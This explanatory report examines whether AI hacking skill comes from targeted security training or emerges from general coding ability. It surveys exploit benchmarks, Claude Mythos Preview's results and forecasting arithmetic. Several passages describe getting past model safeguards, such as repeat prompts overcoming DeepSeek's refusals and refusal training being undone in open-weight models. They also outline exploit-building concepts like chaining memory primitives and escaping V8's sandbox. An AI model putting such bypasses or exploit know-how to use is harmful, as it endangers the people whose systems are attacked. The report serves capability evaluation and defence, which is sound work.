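# Cyber-specialised and general AI models: how trained-in and emergent hacking capabilities differ in risk

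## What do "trained for" and "emergent" mean for a model's hacking skill?

Large language models are programs that produce text, including code, by predicting what comes next. With a command line and a few hours, a strong model can find flaws in software (vulnerabilities) and write working attacks on them (exploits). Some developers deliberately train a model on security work. Others train a large model to program and reason, and it becomes good at hacking as a result. It isn't obvious whether this difference in training affects the danger, partly because "trained for" is ambiguous. A model goes through several kinds of training, and each can include security work.

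### Where the skill can enter

A model begins as a very large set of random numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the developer feeds it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Formally, training lowers the average of −log p, where p is that probability. This teaches the model some security even if nobody chooses security as a subject, because the public internet holds decades of vulnerability reports, patches, competition write-ups and exploit code. A model that predicts such text well has learned part of what its writers knew.

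Continued pre-training uses the same method as pre-training, but on a narrower set of text. A team that wants a security model can take a finished general model and train it on more advisories, manuals and source code. In supervised fine-tuning, the team instead prepares worked examples, each pairing a task with a good solution, and trains the model to reproduce the solutions. For security work, an example might be the full record of someone solving a practice challenge, including the dead ends.

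Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Security suits this method unusually well because a machine can check the result, such as whether a program crashed or a secret string is correct. Vendors already sell such tasks. *The security evaluation environment frontier labs actually need*, an advertisement from the training-data company Turing, offers a set of security tasks for both post-training and evaluation. An advertisement is weak evidence of what the labs buy, but it does show that the same task can be used to train a model or to test it.

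Training in general programming is hard to classify. A developer who rewards a model for repairing bugs in large codebases is teaching it to read unfamiliar code, run a debugger and recover from failed attempts, all of which exploit writers do. A targeted capability is one the developer deliberately trained for, so hacking skill that comes from bug-fixing practice is, strictly, not targeted. It is unclear whether that skill would count as targeted if a few hundred of the tasks in a very large programming mix were security tasks, and an outsider who cannot inspect the mix has to rely on the developer's description of it.

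A model may still learn a subject in later training if it was left out of an earlier stage. In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on open-weight protein models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. It found that filtering the pre-training data worked as a safeguard but would not necessarily hold up against later fine-tuning. This finding applies only loosely to hacking, which depends much more than biology on general programming.

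### Three meanings of "emergent"

A capability may be called emergent because the developer did not set out to train it, because smaller models lack it and larger ones abruptly have it, or because the developer did not expect it. It is clearest to use "emergent" only for the first meaning, and "sudden" and "unforeseen" for the other two.

Theft from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, shows how intent, suddenness and predictability can vary independently. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model must find a flaw in such a contract and take the money. The test runs in a local simulation, and the score is the number of simulated dollars taken. When the Anthropic team plotted its models' scores against release date on a logarithmic scale, the points fell roughly along a straight line,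 which later became steeper. If the whole improvement came from general training in code, the skill would be emergent in the sense that it was not intended, but it would not be sudden, and anyone who had seen the earlier points could have guessed that the next model would take more. A laboratory might instead train hard on exploit tasks and get a far stronger model than it planned for, making the capability targeted but also sudden and unforeseen.

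Whether a capability seems to emerge suddenly also depends on which skill is tested and how it is scored. In the same post, Cheng and colleagues call the exploit-writing ability of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted general model of April 2026, a "step-change", so a single model can look like a sudden advance in one security skill but a continuation of the earlier trend in another. Some jumps may come from the scoring. Lee and Brumley (2026) point out in *ExploitBench* that writing an exploit involves a series of separate steps, while most tests record only a pass or a fail. If each new model gets a few steps further than the last, such a test will show only failures until a model completes the final step, and the gradual progress will look like a sudden jump.

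Whether a capability was "unforeseen" depends on who was making the prediction and what they predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two new models had substantially exceeded the institute's earlier trend estimates, and by December the speed of progress had caught AISI off guard, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But AISI had been building harder tests all year because it expected better models, so it foresaw the improvement but misjudged when it would come. That is a milder failure than not suspecting that a skill could exist. AISI is also an outside evaluator, so its surprise doesn't show what the developers themselves expected.

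### Capability, willingness and safeguards

A model can fail a hacking test even when it has the skill to pass. Its capability is the most it can do when somebody competent is trying to bring it out. Evaluators call that effort elicitation, and it includes prompting, tools, larger token budgets and sometimes further training. No evaluator tries everything, so a measured capability is best read as a lower bound. AISI describes its own trend estimates as lower bounds. It limited every task to 2.5 million tokens so that old and new models stayed comparable.

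A model's hacking skill is separate from its willingness to use it. Developers train models to refuse some requests, including ones the models could carry out. A model may also have system-level safeguards around it, which are filters and monitors that block or flag some requests and answers.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) encountered all three layers in *ExploitGym*. They tested models under access programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic switch off the filters for approved security research but leave trained refusals in place. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still declined 36 times to continue with an exploit. The team then turned OpenAI's default filters back on for a stronger model, GPT-5.5, without changing the model's parameters. The filters stopped it before it used any tool in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it never got beyond looking around.

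Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, people can run the model outside the developer's own systems, where the developer's filters no longer work. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that anyone who holds the parameters can often undo it easily. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests when AISI tested it, mostly on reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

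"Cyber model" on a product page could mean several things. The developer may have given the model more security training. It may have left the model's skill unchanged but relaxed the refusals so that defenders can do their work. Or it may be offering an ordinary model with the filters turned off for customers it has checked. Only the extra training makes the model a better hacker, though the other two changes can considerably affect what a customer gets out of it. Journalists use the label even more loosely. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* describes Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as "security-focused models", though both are general models.

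### Three kinds of model

A general model is a large model trained for many kinds of task, such as Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A cyber-specialised model is any model that has had further training for security work. The term covers two very different kinds of model, small specialists and cyber variants. A small specialist has at most a few tens of billions of parameters and is usually built on an open-weight base, so a university group or a modest company can afford to train and run it. A cyber variant is made by a frontier developer, which takes its own general model, the parent model, and trains it further for security, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber.

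To find out how much hacking skill specialised training adds, it is much fairer to compare a cyber variant with its parent model than to compare a small specialist with a large general model. The specialist and the general model also differ in size, training data and usually in who can get access to them, so a higher score for either is weak evidence about the effect of specialisation. Even in the comparison with the parent, further training can make a model refuse less as well as hack better. If the parent refused some of the tasks, part of the difference in score comes from willingness, not skill.

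### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that announcements often fail to distinguish. Vulnerability discovery is finding a weakness, for instance by reading source code. Exploit development is turning a known weakness into a way to do something unauthorised, such as running the attacker's own code. An attacker needs both skills, but discovery alone is very useful to a defender, who can repair a flaw once it is known. A working exploit also helps prove that a suspected flaw is real and worth fixing first.

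Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collected about fifteen public security benchmarks in June 2026 and found that most measure how well a model builds exploits. It found no benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code that left the best models much room to improve. High scores from that period are therefore mainly evidence of skill at exploitation.

### What the main tests require

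The tests differ most in how much of the work somebody has already done for the model.

In a capture-the-flag task, a format borrowed from human hacking competitions, the designers build a small target with a weakness in it and hide a secret string, the flag, behind the weakness. A model passes if it submits the right string. AISI keeps a suite of 96 narrow tasks in four grades of difficulty, from tasks a technically literate novice could manage to tasks for specialists with ten or more years of experience, and it reports the average success rate in each grade. It also converts the results into a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Only six tasks run to eight hours or more. AISI has timed people on a little over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest.

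*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,507 old vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, nearly all of them written in C or C++. The vulnerabilities come from a Google service that feeds programs random inputs to find ones that break them. In the standard setting, the model receives the unrepaired code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The input must crash the unrepaired version but not the repaired one, which ties the crash to the flaw in question. In an easier setting the model also sees where the original crash occurred, and in the easiest it sees the repair as well. In the hardest it gets only the code and must find a flaw without guidance. Epoch AI judges the standard test essentially saturated. It estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to act on, and it suspects that models lose further points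 by crashing the program through some other flaw.

Making a program crash falls far short of attacking it. ExploitGym, which some of the same researchers built, begins roughly where CyberGym stops. It gives the model the crashing input, which the model must turn into a working exploit. Of its 898 vulnerabilities, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers) and 193 are in the Linux kernel. The model again proves success with a flag, which it can read only by running code that it has no permission to run. A second model then reads the record of the attempt and checks whether the exploit used the assigned flaw, because models often get in through a different one.

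ExploitGym's headline counts come from runs of at most two hours with the standard defences switched off, and the team re-ran only the successes with defences on. The highest achievable count is also lower than 898. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60 to 70% of the flaws let an attacker run code at all, even without the defences.

ExploitBench is much smaller and much stricter. Lee and Brumley chose 41 flaws, all in V8, and left every default defence on. The model gets the repair as well as a description of each flaw, so the test involves little discovery. The model's score is the number of capabilities it demonstrates out of 16, which are grouped into five tiers. From lowest to highest, the tiers are reaching the faulty code, triggering the fault, gaining limited control of memory inside the sandbox (the walled-off area where V8 keeps a web page's data), gaining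 control of memory outside it, and running any code. Programs check each capability, using random values that change on each run so that the model cannot pass by printing a guess. Each attempt gets 300 turns, a turn being one round of reasoning and one action. Lee and Brumley prefer a turn limit to a time limit because some models took about eight times as many turns as others within ExploitGym's two hours.

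They also dislike using a language model as judge. In ExploitGym, this problem looks real but small. When two researchers labelled 58 of the successful attempts by hand, one judge model agreed with them on all 58 and the other, Claude, agreed on 56. Both of Claude's mistakes favoured the model being tested. Claude was the only judge for the runs of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, so the success counts for those two models could be slightly high.

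*FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Its challenges use real phones, databases, routers and hosted services in which nobody has planted a flaw, though a minority use old versions with known flaws. The model gets only a starting position and an objective, such as reading a protected file, and a hidden value proves that it succeeded. Since nobody knows in advance whether a route exists, Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty as Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite, then corrects the prediction after seeing how models perform.

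Real systems also change during testing as vendors fix flaws and other flaws become public, so Irregular compares models only on the same dated snapshot and at the same time. The suite has grown from 197 challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* to 226 in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, so solve counts from the two assessments are not comparable. The challenges are also not always fully realistic, because in one browser challenge Irregular had turned off the sandbox that would normally contain the damage. Alongside FrontierCyber, Irregular runs two more conventional suites: Atomic Challenges, which each have a single objective, and CyScenarioBench, in which a model must complete multi-stage operations from start to finish.

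AISI's cyber ranges test that kind of stamina on simulated networks. The best known, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* scores attempts by the average number of steps completed, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and also counts full completions. Another range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI watched one model get stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that range, so its failure didn't show how it would have handled the industrial part. In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, the designers have built in a route for it to find, nobody is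 defending, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

Zero Energy, which AISI made public in December 2026, removes some of these reasons for reassurance. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route. The goal is to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that substantial gaps remain. Automated protection runs on the machines, but there is no security team to respond, and AISI had to turn off one family of Windows defences that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's configuration also let models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

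## Did general models learn to hack without being trained for it?

Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview learned to hack without being explicitly trained for it. On 7 April 2026, the day the company announced the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have ..." They attributed the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and argued that the same improvements that make the model better at repairing flaws also make it better at exploiting them.

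"These capabilities" refers to the results they had just reported, which mostly concerned writing exploits. The sentence doesn't rule out security material somewhere in the training. Some retellings do, including the news summary *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, which says Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. That claim is much stronger, and Anthropic's earlier work gives some reason to doubt it.

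### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Six months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) similarly described Claude's hacking skills as "byproducts" of building a generally useful assistant. But Anthropic no longer wanted to rely on byproducts, so it had assigned a small research team to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding vulnerabilities, patching them and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and malware.

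The security work seems to have helped. Sonnet 4.5 was cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1 and only two months newer, yet it solved more of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, with one attempt per task than Opus 4.1 solved with ten. Anthropic credits the security work for this improvement, though the two models also differed in their general training.

Anthropic has therefore deliberately trained at least one general model for security, and neither post explains whether that training carried over into later models. It would be a little surprising if the company had built useful training tasks and then dropped them. If it kept using them, Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws comes partly from deliberate training, though its skill at exploiting those flaws could still be emergent.

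The results fit that reading fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest Claude model before Mythos Preview, was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them without help. Mythos Preview improved most at exploitation, the skill that the Sonnet 4.5 team had avoided. This somewhat supports Anthropic's claim, but only if the company was still avoiding exploitation when it trained Mythos Preview.

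Pre-training leaves a second gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". It doesn't list the reinforcement-learning tasks. The training data evidently included at least some published security writing, because the model sometimes cited other people's published walkthroughs when Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel.

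This is partly why they preferred to test the model on zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws, so it can't have memorised the answers. It can still have learned the method from text, and Carlini and colleagues agree that the techniques Mythos Preview used are well understood. In at least one case, though, it went beyond the public record. Cheng and colleagues quote Seunghyun Lee, who helped build ExploitBench, as saying that Mythos Preview exploited an old flaw in V8 using a plan that Lee and another expert had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex.

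A developer could also have trained a model heavily on fixing bugs and still truthfully say that it never "explicitly" trained the model to attack anything.

Outsiders can check whether a model can hack much more easily than they can check how it learned to. AISI ran its own tests on Mythos Preview, and ExploitBench's builders verified the transcripts of the model's attempts, but test results and transcripts don't show what the training contained. Settling the question would require training the same model twice, once with every security task removed, and only a frontier developer could afford that.

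OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) describes a general coding model as the first that the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". This implies that OpenAI had not directly trained its earlier models to do so. One of them, GPT-5.2, still solved 67.7% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, so a general model can apparently solve most of these challenges without such training.

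GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.6%, a ten-point gain. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that gain came from the security training and how much from the model's large improvement at ordinary command-line work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line skill, it scored 77.3%, against 64.0% for the previous Codex model. The two models were almost level on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

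### Why a better programmer might be a better hacker

The shared-skills explanation is easy to believe because the model Carlini and colleagues used looked for security flaws the way a programmer tracks down an ordinary bug. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess, adding debugging code where needed. It repeated this until it could either demonstrate a flaw or report that there was none.

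Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had already found serious vulnerabilities without special tools or prompts, by reading and reasoning about code as a human researcher would. Fuzzers, the traditional tool, rely on random inputs instead.

Exploitation requires more knowledge specific to security. An exploit writer starts with a crash that a programmer would simply fix, and has to turn it into a primitive, a small, dependable ability such as reading memory that should be off limits. The writer must then usually combine several primitives while getting past defences designed to prevent this. This requires detailed knowledge of how programs arrange their memory and how the defences work, which ordinary programming rarely teaches.

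Carlini and colleagues call exploit writing "a mostly mechanical process" of chaining well-understood primitives, and add that most human attackers don't invent new techniques either. A model could learn those primitives from pre-training text, and training in code and reasoning could give it the ability to apply them over hours of trial and error.

Opus 4.6 was already a very good programmer but managed only a handful of exploits, which counts against the idea that exploitation is mostly programming. On ExploitBench, every model that Cheng and colleagues report on could reach or trigger the assigned flaws, a task that resembles debugging. Models managed the work peculiar to exploitation much later. Only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress inside V8's sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of it.

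This pattern could arise without special training if an exploit takes many steps. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then completes the exploit with probability p¹⁰, which is about 3% at p = 0.7 and about 60% at p = 0.95. This calculation is simplified, since a model can retry steps in a real attempt, but a moderate improvement at each step can still turn near-certain failure into frequent success.

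One case suggests that Opus 4.6 had many of the necessary skills. An independent security company got it to exploit a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but a person had to guide it. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview found and exploited the same flaw with no help after the initial request. This suggests that a large part of the difference between the models was autonomy, as Anthropic claims.

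The skill has limits too. Mythos Preview found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any into a remote exploit, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did much better at attacks that start from an ordinary account on the machine. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious to become less effective against models, but expect those that impose a hard barrier to remain useful.

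Shared skills could plausibly explain the jump, but reinforcement learning on a few hundred exploit tasks would also raise p, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

### How large was the change?

The largest differences between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are in tests that require a finished exploit.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2 | 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
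| Open-source programs fully taken over | 0 | 10 | Carlini and colleagues |
| ExploitGym: exploits using the assigned flaw, out of 898 | 15 | 157 | Cheng and colleagues |
| ExploitGym: flags captured through any flaw | 36 | 226 | Cheng and colleagues |
| ExploitBench: flaws leading to full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 21 | Cheng and colleagues |

These tests were not equally realistic. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 had several hundred attempts, and both models attacked a stand-in for the browser that lacked its sandbox and other defences. The ExploitGym counts also come from runs with the standard defences off. ExploitBench left the defences on, so its result is probably the most informative. Its 21 successes are pooled from six attempts at each flaw, though, and three of those attempts used extra prompts that encouraged the model to use all its allowed turns. The only other model on the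 leaderboard to achieve full code execution did so on two flaws and needed a proprietary scaffold (custom software that organises a model's work).

Anthropic ran the Claude trials in every row of the table, though ExploitBench's builders checked the trials on their benchmark. AISI's tests are more independent. In its suite of narrow hacking tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. AISI described this as continued improvement, and saw a more marked advance in its simulated network attacks.

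The gap on smart contracts was still large, but much smaller than the tenfold difference on ExploitGym. Cheng and colleagues tested the models on 12 contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended, giving each model eight attempts per contract. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model.

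### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI tried to put all the public evidence on one scale. Its Cyber-ECI combines the fifteen or so benchmarks it had collected, using a modified form of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the organisation's general measure of model ability. The general index gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope a, and it assumes that the model's score is close to

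score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Fitting all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together makes it possible to compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they were run on.

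Epoch had to make several judgements about the data. It scored ExploitGym out of about 584 (65% of the total) to allow for flaws that can't be exploited, and found that any cap of 50% or more gave much the same answer. It capped CyberGym at 95% to allow for the vague descriptions. It treated each of AISI's four difficulty levels as a separate benchmark and read many of the scores off published charts. Some developers report the average result of a single attempt, while others report whether any of eight or twelve attempts succeeded. Only one of the benchmarks, a Microsoft test of writing rules to detect attacks, is explicitly about defence.

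On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would have reached the April model's level in about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The Mythos interval is wide enough to include both an unusually good release, at three months, and more than a year of progress arriving at once, at thirteen.

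The review also helps explain why some people saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some published comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the April version Anthropic gave its partners. AISI also got stronger results when it received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model). Many of the first comparisons also relied on benchmarks such as Cybench and CyberGym, on which the best models scored close to the maximum, so a difference between them would have been hard to see.

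Most of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's smart-contract test. Anthropic ran the Claude trials on three of those four, so the index is less independent of the company than its fifteen benchmarks might make it appear. Still, AISI's results agree with Anthropic's, and outside researchers received the ExploitBench transcripts. The jump in exploitation therefore looks real, though these results don't show whether Anthropic intended it.

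### Finding flaws is a weaker case

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in vulnerability discovery. It had no suitable benchmark, so it counted the vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations published. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

The rise coincided with both the model's release and a great deal of new spending. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI was funding similar work. With a large budget, even an older model can find many flaws. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym's projects, the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in 5% of them with one attempt and in over 33% with thirty. The extra attempts raised the rate more than the upgrade from Sonnet 4 had, which took the single-attempt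 figure from about 2% to 5%.

Reports from Glasswing partners are inconclusive. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview on a par with elite security researchers, and Amazon's cloud division considered it better than earlier models. Palo Alto Networks said three weeks of work with frontier models equalled a year of conventional testing, but those models included OpenAI's. Epoch points out that these organisations received free credits and so aren't entirely neutral. It also cites the startup AISLE's claim that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

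In a fairer comparison, with the number of attempts fixed, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Opus 4.6 produced at most about 275 crashes in the two least serious grades, while Mythos Preview produced 595. A crash isn't always a vulnerability, and a single run of the newer model may have cost more, but Mythos Preview was perhaps twice as good at finding faults, a much smaller improvement than it showed at exploiting them.

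The best-known counterexample is curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer writes in daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that he accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the report. The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent several hours checking them and agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives that described documented behaviour, and the team considered the other "just a bug". Epoch counts all four as false positives. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with very few mistakes.

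The developer concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been mainly marketing, and he saw no evidence that it found flaws at a more advanced level than earlier tools had. He added that this was only one codebase. It was also an unusually hard one to judge by, because the easier flaws in curl were already gone. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

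One scan is too little evidence for Epoch's inference that earlier models had found everything Mythos Preview could have found. Weeks later, the lead developer wrote on daniel.haxx.se that curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for the project. Some of the other eleven may predate the scan, but new reports were arriving at more than one a day, so there was evidently plenty left to find. A second scan with different prompts might have found more. The scan also did not test Mythos Preview's strongest skill, writing exploits.

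Exploit skill may still help a model find flaws, because the model can use it to check its own findings. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws comes mostly from this checking, which leads to fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Carlini and colleagues had human experts review 198 of the model's reports, and the experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. The curl team, however, rejected four of the five vulnerabilities the model reported.

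## Can such a capability be predicted before it appears?

Claude Opus 4.6 almost never finished an exploit and Mythos Preview often did, so counting only finished exploits would have given very little warning. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models really gain abilities this abruptly. The debate has been mostly about arithmetic and quiz questions, but it matters for hacking because most hacking tests also record only success or failure.

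### The dispute over sudden abilities

A new model's average error in guessing the next token is fairly easy to predict, because it falls along a smooth curve as the developer uses more computing power for training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that did not improve so smoothly. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, whether or not the developer intended it. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 68 billion, so the threshold depended on the model as well as the task.

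Experts have also misread failures. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected its basic design caused the failure. Google's PaLM later managed the task at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model with N parameters gets each token of an answer right with probability

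p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so that p rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. If the answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right or wrong independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. As with the ten-step exploit considered earlier, steady improvement at each token then looks like a leap in a test that accepts only perfect answers.

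Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved steadily with model size instead of leaping. When they asked many more questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, relied on two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives no credit unless the model ranks the correct option first.

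Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six tasks, they found that small models were already giving more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat. They considered this explanation incomplete, partly because it didn't help them predict when the scores would rise.

Later work suggests that some jumps remain when models are scored on a continuous measure. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), researchers measured the probability that models gave to the correct option on two large multiple-choice exams. It improved only after a model's pre-training error had fallen below a threshold. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found the same pattern on one of those exams and on a test of common sense.

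Researchers had not settled this question by late 2026. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to the definition of "emergent". If the word means unpredictable, an ability stops being emergent once somebody finds a measure that predicts it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites further cases of emergence that appear under continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scoring and looks for continuous signs of change inside the models, but still finds discontinuities, though only in small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Scoring probably explains many of the jumps and something else a few.

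This is only partly reassuring for hacking, where success is close to all-or-nothing. An attacker who fails at the last step of stealing a company's database doesn't get the data. As Snell and colleagues point out, the measure that matters for policy may be discontinuous even if another measure is smooth. Schaeffer's argument is still useful to defenders, because it implies that they could see a jump coming by scoring the separate steps.

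### The arithmetic of a 32-step attack

Researchers can try to predict such a capability using The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack. If a model has an independent chance p of completing each step, it completes the whole attack with probability p³². If an attempt ends at the first failure, the model completes an average of p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p) steps.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed |
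|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19.4% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52.4% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72.5% | 27.2 |

In April 2026, AISI reported that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 attempts, making it the first model to finish. In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

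In the simple calculation, an average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 to about 97.6%. Halving the failure rate at each step would therefore be enough to take a model from Opus 4.6's average to Mythos Preview's. Before April, someone tracking only completed attacks would have recorded zero, even though the step counts showed that a model could already get halfway.

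The calculation predicts completed attacks less well. At 95.3% per step, Opus 4.6 should have finished about two attempts in ten. It finished none, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time if the calculation were right. Mythos Preview should have finished between four and five, but AISI saw it finish three. Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance, but there are good reasons to expect a poor fit.

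The steps aren't equally hard. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes them as falling into nine milestones and requiring skills as different as stealing credentials and reverse engineering. Suppose a model succeeds at 31 steps 99% of the time and at the remaining step only 10% of the time. Its average success rate is 96%, which would give it a 29% chance of finishing if it applied to every step, but the true chance is 7%. A single missing skill can keep the completion rate near zero for a long time, and the rate rises quickly once a new model has that skill.

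Retries also improve a model's chances. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and gets one independent second try whenever it fails, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing rises from 3.4% to 72.5%. In practice, retries depend on the computing budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that progress rises with the logarithm of the computing power used on an attempt, with no plateau. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore adds roughly the same amount of progress, and a forecast of a model's capability is incomplete unless it specifies how much computing power the attacker uses.

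Successful steps may also cluster in some attempts. If a model makes no mistakes in half its attempts and succeeds at only 80% of steps in the other half, it averages 90% per step but finishes about half the time, instead of the 3.4% expected if steps were independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that even the tokens of a sum are not independent. The steps of an attack are surely less so when each relies on what the model learned in earlier ones.

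The number of times a model completes a test may give little advance warning of a new capability. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial network, but a later checkpoint of nominally the same model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Forecasting from general test scores

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed a way to forecast an ability without training new models. They gathered scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming for 77 open models from 21 families. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, so they could use a statistical technique called principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to three numbers while keeping about 97% of the variation. The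 first number roughly measures general ability and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The other two mostly reflect reasoning and programming. Within a family, the numbers rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

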